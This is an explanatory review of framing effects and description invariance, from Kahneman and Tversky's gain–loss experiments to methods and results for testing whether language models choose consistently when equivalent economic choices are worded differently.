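# Do language models choose consistently when the same economic choice is described differently?

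## What makes two choice problems economically equivalent?

Two descriptions of a choice are *economically equivalent* when every option leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities under both. Banks and financial technology firms are building language models into customer service, financial advice and risk assessment (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025, *Behavioral Economics of AI*), and social scientists use the models to study human behaviour. In all these settings, somebody describes a choice to the model in words, and the same choice can nearly always be described differently. Psychologists and economists asked whether people choose alike under equivalent descriptions long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary and many of the test questions come from that earlier work.

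For example, in *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) put a pair of questions to students and university faculty. They asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds on top of what they owned, then choose between a further 500 for sure and a 50% chance of a further 1,000. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. (These were large sums, as the median family took home about 3,000 a month.) Adding the initial gift to each option gives the amounts people would end up with.

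| Frame | Gift | Sure option | Risky option (50% each) | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 1,000 | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 | 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, or 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 | 84% |
| Losses | 2,000 | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 | 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, or 2,000 − 0 = 2,000 | 31% |

Both groups chose between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but their choices were very different. Each description is a *frame*, and a systematic change of choice between economically equivalent frames is a *framing effect*. The size of the effect is the *framing gap*, which is the share choosing an option under one frame minus the share choosing it under the other, here 53 percentage points. Different people answered the two questions, so we can't tell from these figures whether any one person was inconsistent. Retellings sometimes get this detail wrong. Bini and colleagues, for example,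 say that the same participants answered both questions.

A *lottery* is an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities, so a sure 1,500 is a lottery with one outcome. The *expected value* of a lottery is its average outcome, weighted by probability. For the risky option this is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,500, the same as the sure option. Someone who cares only about expected value is therefore indifferent and can choose differently in the two frames without contradiction. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) allow for this exception in a footnote to *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. It deserves more prominence when the chooser is a machine, because a program that compares expected values will find them equal and need some other way to choose.

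Most people do not treat the two options as a tie. Economists usually model them with *expected utility*, the average of the values that an agent places on final outcomes, again weighted by probability. Write w for a person's wealth before the gift and u for the value of ending up with a given total. The sure option is better when

u(w + 1,500) > ½ u(w + 1,000) + ½ u(w + 2,000).

Both frames lead to this inequality. If extra money matters less the more one has (u is "concave"), the sure option is better. For example, with u as the square root and w at zero, it scores 38.7 against 38.2 for the gamble. Other shapes of u make the gamble better. The majorities preferred the sure option in one frame and the gamble in the other, and no u can produce that pattern.

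Kahneman and Tversky inferred that their subjects ignored the gift, because both options included it, and judged each option's outcomes as gains or losses relative to a *reference point*. This was existing wealth plus 1,000 in one frame and existing wealth plus 2,000 in the other.

Shifting the reference point differs from turning gains into actual losses. In the same paper, 80% of 95 people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the sums became losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. This change, called *reflection*, replaces every gain with an equal loss, so people end up with different amounts of money. Someone who switches from the sure option to the gamble has answered two different questions, so the switch is not evidence of sensitivity to wording.

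### Description invariance

*Description invariance* is the requirement that a choice depend on the options' outcomes and probabilities, and not on how anyone describes them. To state it formally, split a choice problem into x, everything that affects the payoffs, and z, the rest of the description. In the 1979 pair, x holds the final amounts and their probabilities, and z holds the way the question divides each amount into a gift and a later change. For every option a, and any two descriptions z and z′, invariance requires

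P(a | x, z) = P(a | x, z′),

where P(a | x, z) is the probability of choosing a when the payoffs are x and the description is z. Choice probabilities may depend on x only, and every framing gap must be zero. The probabilities leave room for a chooser who wavers. Somebody who takes the gamble 40% of the time satisfies the requirement as long as it stays at 40% in every frame.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, model framing without probabilities. They write the chosen option as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame, meaning observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. They warn against applying the idea too broadly. A matchmaker who picks a man from the set A for a woman f will rightly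 pick different men for different women, because the outcome is the match itself, so f is not a frame. The notation alone doesn't determine which details belong to the economic problem and which to the frame. Researchers have to justify that classification in each case, and much of the dispute over framing effects is about how to make it.

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman rank the main assumptions behind expected utility by their normative appeal. Cancellation, the rule that a choice should ignore any circumstance in which all options have the same outcome, ranks lowest, and many theorists reject it. Transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C) ranks higher. Dominance and invariance rank highest. Tversky and Kahneman consider invariance, the requirement that a choice not depend on how the options are described, so basic that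 theorists tend to assume it without stating it.

Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, give two ways to choose consistently when the same problem is described differently. A chooser can convert every problem into one standard form before judging it, such as final totals with their probabilities, or go by expected value alone, which is the same in every form. People do not spontaneously do the first, and few would accept the second for their own finances. Kahneman and Tversky note that business students are advised to think in total assets so that equivalent problems take the same form, but that this advice is easier to give than to follow.

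z can contain more than gains and losses. Another of the 1979 questions described a two-stage game. Players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing in the first stage and a 25% chance of reaching the second, which offered a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. They had to choose before the game began. Multiplying the probabilities gives a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Of the 141 people who read the two-stage version, 78% chose the 3,000 option, compared with 35% of the 95 people who read the multiplied-out version. This is a 43-point difference, even though every outcome in both versions is a gain.

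### The disease problem and prospect theory

In the best-known framing experiment, published in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the sure programme 400 people would die, and under the risky one there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure programme. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The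 framing gap, which is the difference in the share choosing the sure programme, is 50 percentage points.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain such results, divides choosing into two phases. First, people simplify the problem, drop whatever the options have in common and settle on a reference point. Then they value the remaining gains and losses, and each further unit matters less the farther it is from the reference point. A sure gain of 500 is therefore worth more than half as much as a gain of 1,000, so people prefer it to a 50% chance of 1,000. Similarly, a sure loss of 500 is more than half as bad as a loss of 1,000, so people prefer the gamble. If we use square roots to illustrate, the sure gain has a value of 22.4 and the gamble 15.8, while the sure loss has a value of −22.4 and the gamble −15.8. The disease problem works the same way, because people who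 read "saved" start counting from 600 deaths and people who read "will die" start from none. The theory also replaces probabilities with "decision weights", which are lower than the stated probabilities when those are moderate or high. This makes sure gains more attractive relative to gambles, and sure losses less attractive. Loss aversion, the theory's claim that losses weigh more than equal gains, doesn't explain the choices in either pair, since it multiplies both sides of the loss comparison by the same factor.

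### Requirements that resemble it

Description invariance is easy to confuse with *procedure invariance*, the principle that different methods of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the classic violation in 1971, in which people chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. The gambles and their descriptions stayed the same while the task changed from choosing to pricing.

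Economists also expect choices to stay consistent when the menu changes. Adding an option that nobody would pick should not alter the choice among the others. Huber and two co-authors showed in 1982 that it does when the added option is a decoy, plainly worse than one of the original options. In Salant and Rubinstein's notation, that experiment changes the menu A, while a test of description invariance changes only the frame f. The boundaries between types of inconsistency are not always clear. Salant and Rubinstein treat a default option as a frame, whereas McKenzie and colleagues list default effects among the violations of procedure invariance.

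### Can equivalent wordings carry different information?

Two sentences are logically equivalent when the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other. Sher and McKenzie argued in 2006 that this is too weak a standard for calling a framing effect irrational. The sentences must also give the listener the same information, and often they don't, because speakers have reasons for choosing their words. In one of their experiments, each participant had a full cup of water and an empty one, poured water from one to the other until both held the same amount, and was then asked to place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. People asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. A listener who hears "half empty" therefore has some evidence that the cup started full. This is called *information leakage*. Likewise, a doctor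 who says that 85% of patients survive, rather than that 15% die, may be hinting that the treatment does better than the usual one, and a patient who takes the hint is behaving sensibly.

Leong and colleagues studied how inferences from wording affect judgment in 2017. People rated a basketball player as more valuable if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%", and those who read the "made" version also tended to guess that typical players score less often. The researchers then gave a third group both percentages, along with a guess about typical players from someone who had seen only one wording. This group's ratings showed the same effect, although nobody had framed the player's record for them. Language models learn from text by people who choose words in these ways, so the objection applies to them as well.

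The leakage argument applies less clearly to choices between a sure thing and a gamble. McKenzie and colleagues, who include Sher, concede that nobody has established leakage in such choices. In each version of the disease problem, both options use the same word, "saved" or "die", so a defender of the argument would have to explain why a speaker who says "saved" is recommending the sure programme over the risky one.

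Mandel proposed more specifically that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second, so switching makes sense. Kühberger had noticed in 1995 that the sure programme states only half of its outcome, while the risky one states both of its possibilities. When he stated the full outcome, that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the framing effect disappeared.

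Later tests gave evidence against the idea that wording explains the whole framing effect. On the research blog Data Colada, Simmons and Nelson (2013) tested Mandel's objection by adding the word "exactly" to the numbers, and still found the effect. DeKay (2024) used nine descriptions of the options in each frame, which makes 81 possible pairings of a gain version with a loss version. In most pairings the two versions contained different information, and the choice among these pairings could change the direction and size of the effect. But in a replication with 1,697 people, the effect was also significant in many of the nine pairings whose descriptions matched.

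Exact and complete wording removes some of the ambiguity, but a framing effect remains that still needs explaining. The money pair is less ambiguous to begin with, since McKenzie and colleagues find it implausible that anyone reads a sure gain of 500 in a gamble as "at least 500". That makes it a cleaner test of description invariance than the disease problem.

Another defence is that a reasonable chooser may not need a settled preference, even when the frames are equivalent. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure in mind. This differs from indifference, because a slight improvement to either option would settle the choice for an indifferent person but might not for someone who has no ranking. McKenzie and colleagues argue that if neither option outranks the other, choosing different options under different frames is not a mistake.

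The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and defends some framing effects as part of good reasoning. When values conflict, a rational person looks at the problem through several frames and considers what each one brings out. Sartre's student, torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother, faced such a conflict. Different frames may properly lead to different choices as long as the conflict stays unresolved. Bermúdez applies this to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to simple choices between sure and risky options. A choice between 1,500 and a coin toss does not seem to involve a conflict of values, so a defence of framing effects in money lotteries has to rest on imprecise preferences.

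Even when preferences are imprecise, choices that are harmless one at a time can add up to a *dominated option*, which is no better than some other option in any respect and worse in at least one. This happened when Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make one choice about gains and another about losses together. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this can happen but doubt that it is common outside the laboratory.

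Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that respondents who saw their own conflicting answers were puzzled and wished to be consistent, but they gave no figures. Frisch collected some in 1993. Among participants who had shown the framing effect on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another agreed that both versions called for the same answer. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether people want their own choices to satisfy description invariance. A bank that delegates a decision to a model can still require it, whatever the model's preferences, because the bank cares about the payoffs.

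### How a language model produces a choice

A researcher puts one of these questions to a model in a *prompt*, a text that contains the choice and usually specifies the form of the answer. Bini and colleagues sent the 1979 pair, among many other questions, to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta through the interface that other software uses. They then sorted the answers into rational ones, ones that matched the human majority, and the rest.

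A model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that the answer is a single letter, A or B, with scores s(A) and s(B). Leaving all other tokens aside, the probability of A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)) / τ)).

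The setting τ is the *temperature*, which the user can often adjust. Raising it brings the probabilities closer to an even split. Lowering it makes the token with the higher score more likely, and at zero the model picks the token with the highest score.

The size of a framing gap depends partly on the sampling temperature. A model might score the sure option 0.2 above the gamble in the gain frame and 0.2 below it in the loss frame. At a temperature of 1, it would pick the sure option 55% of the time in the gain frame and 45% in the loss frame, a gap of 10 points. With the same scores, the gap would be 76 points at a temperature of 0.1 (88% versus 12%) and 100 points at zero.

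*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) interprets such scores as the utilities of a chooser whose behaviour is partly random, and sets conditions for this interpretation. One is that the probability should fall on the options in the menu and not on other tokens. Another is that an option's value should not depend on its label, because a model's preference for the letter A can otherwise look like a preference for the option labelled A. A model that is indifferent between two options, and doesn't favour whichever comes first, should give each letter half of the probability.

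Reading scores off the first token works for a *conversational model*, which answers directly. A *reasoning model* first writes out its reasoning, and its final letter depends on what it has just written. Its probability of choosing the sure option is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, which researchers can in practice only estimate by sending the same prompt many times. The model can also use its written reasoning to add the gift to each option before it picks, a step that Kahneman and Tversky's subjects left out. If it then compares expected values, it gets 1,500 for both options, and the wording may still affect which one it picks.

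## How can a test tell a framing effect from noise or from a real difference?

A model that samples its answers at random will sometimes answer differently in two frames even if the wording has no effect. Different answers may also be justified because the two descriptions lead to different payoffs. A researcher has to rule out both explanations before calling a changed answer a framing effect, and does much of that work while writing the prompts, before any model answers them.

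### Writing the two prompts

For money problems, the surest way to prove equivalence is to write out every final amount with its probability under each frame, as in the table for the 1979 pair. When the choice is told as a story, people also need to read and compare the versions. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. Each scenario has two versions, one giving the chance that things go well and the other the chance that they don't. A program checked that the two percentages added up to 100. Two annotators then read every scenario to confirm that the decision, facts and consequences were the same in both versions, and that neither sounded more severe apart from the intended difference in wording. The researchers rewrote any scenario that failed and checked it again.

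Rewording a choice can easily change the facts by accident. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested rewordings that were meant to preserve the facts, and a language model used as a judge rated them highly for doing so. One rewording describes the consequences of one option in the short term ("this week") and those of the other in the long term ("months from now"). Timing matters to anyone who prefers to have a benefit sooner, so it is arguably part of the payoffs and not of the description. Another rewording turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a moderator could reasonably take as different evidence about the post. Some of the changed answers in such a test may therefore be sensible responses to new information.

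A test must also keep the subject of the story the same across frames. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) began with four scenarios, each with 600 units of something at risk. The disease outbreak and the reserve fund used gain wording, while the storm and the wildfire used loss wording. If a model had chosen the safe option more often in the outbreak than in the storm, either the wording or the subject could have been the reason. They therefore wrote a mirrored version of each scenario, so that every subject appeared in both frames. The 198 students in the same project saw only the original four, with the gains first, so the effect of wording on their choices can't be separated from the effects of subject and order.

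Each frame then goes into a new conversation. People remember earlier questions, which is one reason to give the two frames to different groups, as Kahneman and Tversky did. A model starts every new conversation from the same state, so a researcher can test both frames on the same model without either answer affecting the other. Bini and colleagues instead put both 1979 questions into one prompt, with an instruction to treat them as completely separate, because they wanted each call to the model to represent one participant. A model given both questions can repeat its answer because the totals match, or it can respond to the contrast between them. The result then describes choices made with both frames in view, whereas users normally supply only one.

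Putting many questions into one prompt can affect consistency even when the questions are not reframed. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models 25 budget decisions, either one at a time in a running dialogue or all at once. They used a standard index to score how closely the choices fit a single set of preferences, with 1 being perfect. For decisions about risk, asking all the questions in one prompt lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.98 to 0.74 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.95 to 0.84. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at or very near 1.

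Experimenters can also show a model a second frame without noticing. Chandramouli and Gernand let models open cards with further details about the two options before choosing. The card on benefits describes outcomes as saved, and the card on the worst case describes them as lost, so a model that opens both has read both wordings. In nearly every case, the framing gap was smaller with cards than without. This could be due to the extra facts, the restated outcomes or the exposure to both wordings, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

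A model may also favor an option because of its position or letter. In the prompt that Bini and colleagues used for the 1979 pair, the sure option is B in both questions, so a model that always answered B would look cautious and perfectly consistent. Chandramouli and Gernand randomized the position of the safe option on every run. Hwang and colleagues made a copy of each of their 24,070 base problems with the labels swapped. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked every question in both orders. Balancing stops a fixed preference for one position from creating a false gap, but it can hide that a model is not reading the options. A model that always answers A will choose each option half of the time in every frame, for a gap of zero. Researchers should therefore report the effect of order separately.

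The answer format should be the same in both frames. When Wang and colleagues replaced free numerical answers with a list of options, the answers changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task. Researchers should also count refusals and unusable answers in each frame. If a model refused in one frame mostly when it would otherwise have gambled with lives, dropping those runs would make it look more cautious in that frame than it is. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on language models, and only four reported how many answers were invalid.

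### Measuring the change

Next, the researcher sends each prompt many times. For problem i, let gᵢ be the probability that the model chooses the sure option in the gain frame, and lᵢ the probability that it does so in the loss frame. Over N problems, the framing gap is

G = (1/N) Σ (gᵢ − lᵢ).

The *change rate* is how often an answer from one frame differs from an answer from the other:

C = (1/N) Σ [gᵢ(1 − lᵢ) + lᵢ(1 − gᵢ)].

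Some change is to be expected from any model that wavers. *Same-frame disagreement* measures how much, as the rate at which two answers to the identical prompt differ. Averaged over the two frames, it is

D = (1/N) Σ [gᵢ(1 − gᵢ) + lᵢ(1 − lᵢ)].

Subtracting D from C leaves

C − D = (1/N) Σ (gᵢ − lᵢ)².

Subtracting how often the model's choices differ within the same frame from how often they differ between frames therefore gives the squared gap between its choice probabilities in the two frames, averaged over problems. This average is zero only if the probabilities are the same in both frames on every problem, which is what description invariance requires.

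Consider three imaginary models that each answer 100 problems. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented model | Behaviour | Change rate | Same-frame disagreement | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm on 70 problems and tosses a coin on the other 30, in both frames | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| B | Always repeats its answer to a prompt; on 15 problems it is safe in the gain frame and gambles in the loss frame | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
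| C | Always repeats its answer to a prompt; 8 problems change as in model B and 7 change the opposite way | 15% | 0% | 1 point |

Model A's 15% is all noise, since its choice changes just as often when the same prompt is repeated, whereas none of model B's 15% is noise. Model C also responds to the wording, but its changes nearly cancel out, so a researcher who looked only at the framing gap would miss them.

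Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for three real models. The advice differed between frames about 34% of the time, and much less often between repeats of the identical prompt. The models sometimes gave different advice for the same prompt even at temperature zero, so a researcher can't assume that this setting removes all the noise.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials but may change between blocks, and that individual answers may contain random errors. If someone with a fixed preference answers wrongly with probability e, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If answers to the same question in the same frame differ 15% of the time, the error rate is then about 8%.

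When a model may also answer "uncertain", changes differ in severity. A *direct reversal* is a pair of answers in which one is "yes" and the other is "no". Its rate is

R = (number of pairs with one "yes" and one "no") / (number of pairs).

R can be far below the change rate. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.6% were direct reversals. All the other changes were moves to or from "uncertain".

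### Paraphrases and familiar problems

To separate a framing effect from sensitivity to wording in general, researchers reword the prompt within the same frame and count how many answers change. Repeating the identical prompt does not measure this sensitivity. Model C, for example, may be nearly indifferent between the options on 15 problems, so that any rewording changes its answer. Its answers would then depend on the wording, but not specifically on whether the options are described as gains or losses.

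Hwang and colleagues compared reworded choices with plain paraphrases in three small open models. One rewording made an option more vivid, changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". It changed 17.4% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 8.6% from Mistral-7B and 14.0% from Qwen2.5-7B. Plain paraphrases changed 18.5%, 11.3% and 14.0%, so the vivid wording changed no more answers than a neutral rewording did. For Llama, however, the vivid wording both changed the answer and moved the choice probabilities by at least 15 points in 9.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for paraphrases. A count of changed answers can therefore miss a real shift, because it treats a small change in probability that flips a near-tie the same as a large one.

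The size of a framing gap can depend on the exact wording. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the frame the same. When the models had no cards to read, the framing gap varied between the versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A researcher who used only one wording could have reported a very different gap for some of these models.

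Adding paraphrases also makes any model look less consistent if the measure is whether an answer ever changed. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the share of questions that models always answered the same way fell steadily as the number of versions rose from one to six. Noise alone can produce this fall. The invented model A gives differing answers on 15% of problems with two versions and 29% with six, because each coin toss is another chance to disagree. The baseline therefore needs as many comparisons as the framing test.

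Famous problems add another difficulty, because a model may answer them from memory. Models have probably read the disease problem, along with descriptions of how people answer it and why those answers are inconsistent. A model could repeat either the human pattern or the textbook correction, and neither would be much evidence of how it would make an unfamiliar decision. Ge and colleagues therefore used lotteries that resembled the classic ones without copying them.

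One familiar problem can account for most of a measured framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand still found a framing gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o once the models could read cards, but almost all of it came from the loss wording of the outbreak scenario, "400 people will die for certain". With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs on that scenario and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% on every other scenario. Without the outbreak scenario, their gaps were 3 points or less. The cause could be memory of the published problem or the mention of deaths. The two versions may also not be exactly equivalent, because one gives only the number saved and the other only the number who die. Testing additional unfamiliar problems about deaths, with both numbers stated, would help to separate these explanations.

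### Showing that a gap is small

A test that finds no significant difference has not shown that the model is invariant, because a small experiment can miss a large gap. Suppose that a model chooses the sure option about half of the time. With n runs per frame, the 95% margin of error on its framing gap is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 / n).

This is 44 points for 10 runs per frame, 25 for 30 and 13 for 120. Someone who ran each frame 10 times and saw no gap could not rule out a true gap of 40 points.

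To show that a gap is small, a researcher first chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and then concludes that the gap is negligible only if the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. Chandramouli and Gernand used a margin of 10 points. They called a model "swayed" if its gap was at least 10 points and the interval excluded zero, "within threshold" if the whole interval lay between −10 and +10, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With four cards, GPT-4.1 had a gap of 4 points and was narrowly within threshold, because its interval ended at 9.4. GPT-4o had a gap of 6 points in the same condition, but its interval extended beyond 10, so the result was inconclusive. The result for students who had opened two or three cards was also inconclusive, because their gap of −4 points had an interval from −18 to 12.

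The choice of margin is a judgment, and it affects the conclusion. Of the 24 combinations of model and card limit in the main comparison, none had an interval that fitted within 5 points, two had intervals that fitted within 10, and six had intervals that fitted within 15. Chandramouli and Gernand fixed their margin in writing after an initial 360 runs and before the other 11,160, so they could not adjust it to suit most of the results. If a model chooses the sure option half of the time, it takes about 190 runs per frame for the interval to fit within 10 points, even when the observed gap is exactly zero.

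A small gap can also mean that one option scored much higher than the other. In the scoring model from the previous section, with a temperature of 1, suppose loss wording lowers the sure option's lead over the gamble by one unit. If the lead falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the model's share of sure choices drops from 62% to 38%, a gap of 24 points. If it falls from 4.5 to 3.5, the share drops only from 99% to 97%. The wording changes the scores equally in both cases, but the second gap would easily fit within the margin.

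Something like this may have happened in the card experiment. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, and when shown cards, all six models chose the safe option in at least 96% of gain-frame runs. When Chandramouli and Gernand analysed the odds of a safe choice instead of percentage points, they found a significant effect of loss wording for every model at every card limit, except Qwen3 at two cards. A good test therefore includes problems where the model is not already almost certain of its choice. In some of these problems, the options should have slightly different expected values, so that a model that goes by expected value has a reason to pick the same option in both frames.

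### Winning and losing the same sums

Researchers have confused reframing with reflection for decades. Reflection replaces gains with equal losses, which creates a different problem. *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects* (Fagley, 1993) corrected an article on judgment errors that had labelled framing effects as reflection effects.

The confusion affects one of the main comparisons of language models. Ge and colleagues gave models pairs of lotteries, first as sums to win and then as the same sums to lose. One pair offers an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500. In the loss version, the model must accept either an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 3,500. They define *frame consistency* as

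1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share choosing one particular option, here the gamble. A model gets the full score of 1 when its choice flips, so that it gambles in one version exactly as often as it plays safe in the other.

Flipping is correct for a chooser that maximizes expected value, which is Ge and colleagues' benchmark for rational choice. The gamble wins or loses 4,000 on average, so it is better than a sure win of 3,500 but worse than a sure loss of 3,500. Other choosers can be just as consistent without flipping. For example, a chooser with the utility function u(x) = −exp(−x/2,500), where x is the change in its wealth, dislikes risk to the same degree at every level of wealth, so its starting point doesn't affect its choices. When winning, its expected utility is −0.25 for the sure option and −0.31 for the gamble. When losing, it is −4.06 for the sure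 option and −6.11 for the gamble. It therefore takes the sure option both times, and because it judges only final outcomes, rewording either problem would not change its choices. Yet its frame consistency is 1 − |0 − (1 − 0)| = 0, the lowest possible score.

| Chooser | To win | To lose | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by expected value | Gamble | Sure loss | 1 |
| Steadily dislikes risk | Sure gain | Sure loss | 0 |
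| Steadily likes risk | Gamble | Gamble | 0 |
| Plays safe with gains and gambles with losses | Sure gain | Gamble | 1 |

The last row shows the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky found in people and explained with a shifting reference point. A chooser with this pattern is the most likely to show a true framing effect, yet it gets a perfect score on this problem.

Ge and colleagues report that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing while conversational models are highly sensitive to it. Their score cannot establish either claim. Other evidence indirectly supports the first, because the reasoning models' choices closely matched those of an expected-value maximiser, which would choose the same way under any rewording. But a conversational model's low score could come from a steady attitude to risk rather than from sensitivity to framing. Chandramouli and Gernand cite Ge and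 colleagues' result as a reason for leaving reasoning models out of their own experiment.

Adding a gift, as in the 1979 pair, easily fixes the problem. The model receives 5,000, then chooses between a sure loss of 1,500 and a 20% chance of losing 5,000. The sure option leaves it with 3,500, and the gamble leaves it with an 80% chance of having 5,000 and a 20% chance of having nothing. These final amounts are the same as in the original winning version, so a consistent chooser should make the same choice in both.

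Even with equivalent frames, the scoring can reward one attitude to risk. On the 1979 pair, Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if the model takes the sure option in both frames, and they classify gambling in both as "other". Expected utility theory allows either pattern, because it does not require risk aversion. It would be clearer to report separately whether the choice changed and which option the model preferred.

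Scoring single pairs of answers also counts random variation as inconsistency. If a model gambles 40% of the time in each frame, two independent answers, one from each frame, will differ in 48% of pairs (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Two answers to the same frame will differ just as often, so a researcher has to measure same-frame disagreement to tell that the wording made no difference.

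## Do models choose differently when outcomes are worded as gains or as losses?

Researchers began putting framing problems to language models with GPT-3, released in 2020. Binz and Schulz (2023), as summarised by Chandramouli and Gernand, found that GPT-3 showed a framing effect on classic vignettes. Hagendorff and two co-authors reported in 2023 that another human-like error, intuitive mistakes on trick questions, had become more common as models grew, then mostly disappeared in ChatGPT. Framing effects lasted longer. *CogBias* (2026) cites two 2024 studies that found effects comparable to those in people, and sometimes stronger ones in models trained to follow instructions.

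### Six conversational models, with and without extra facts

In their November 2026 experiment, Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices from six models that answered directly: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Qwen3 235B from Alibaba and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. In every scenario, the safe option keeps a third of what is at risk, and the gamble keeps either everything or nothing. For the outbreak and the storm, the gamble has a 1-in-3 chance of keeping everything, so both options keep the same amount on average. For the reserve fund and the wildfire, the prompt gives the chance as somewhere between 10% and 50%, so the gamble could be better or worse on average.

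The main comparison combines the original scenarios with their mirrored versions. Each model answered about 120 times per frame at each limit on how many information cards it could open.

| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain / loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
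| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model gambled more under loss wording. Gemini had the smallest gap between the two wordings, at 27 points (confidence interval 18 to 36). All six models also had gaps of at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored scenarios, taken separately, so the effect did not depend on which subjects appeared in which frame. The models differed mostly in how they responded to loss wording, where the share of safe choices ranged from 5% to 70%.

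As in the disease problem, the description of the safe option gives only half of its outcome. A model can find the missing number with one subtraction, but the experiment doesn't show how large the gaps would be if the prompt included it.

The outbreak scenario is also ambiguous. Its introduction says that the disease will probably "affect" 600 people, but not that all of them would die without a response. A reader of the gain version, in which 200 people are saved, might therefore expect some of the other 400 to recover, whereas the loss version says that 400 will die. This could help explain why GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, once they could read cards, still responded to the wording of the outbreak but hardly to the wording of anything else. The other three scenarios are less ambiguous, since equipment, money or forest that nobody saves is lost.

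All six gaps were smaller when the models could open two cards than when there were no cards. However, only two of the 18 gaps with cards were within the 10-point margin (GPT-4.1 at four cards and Qwen3 at two). By the experiment's criteria, ten exceeded the margin and six were inconclusive. Some of these classifications changed when Chandramouli and Gernand included the paraphrases, which gave the original scenarios more weight because only those had paraphrases. GPT-4.1 was then within the margin with two or more cards, and GPT-4o with three or more.

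Some of the drop between no cards and two may come from the change in format rather than from the information. Without cards, a model reads the scenario and answers at once. With cards, it first names the ones it wants and then answers in a second turn. The format stays the same between two and four cards, so this comparison is easier to interpret, although a higher limit also changes which cards a model picks. From two cards to four, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points for four models but grew by 8 points for Qwen3 and by 30 for GPT-4o-mini, whose gap was then larger than with no cards.

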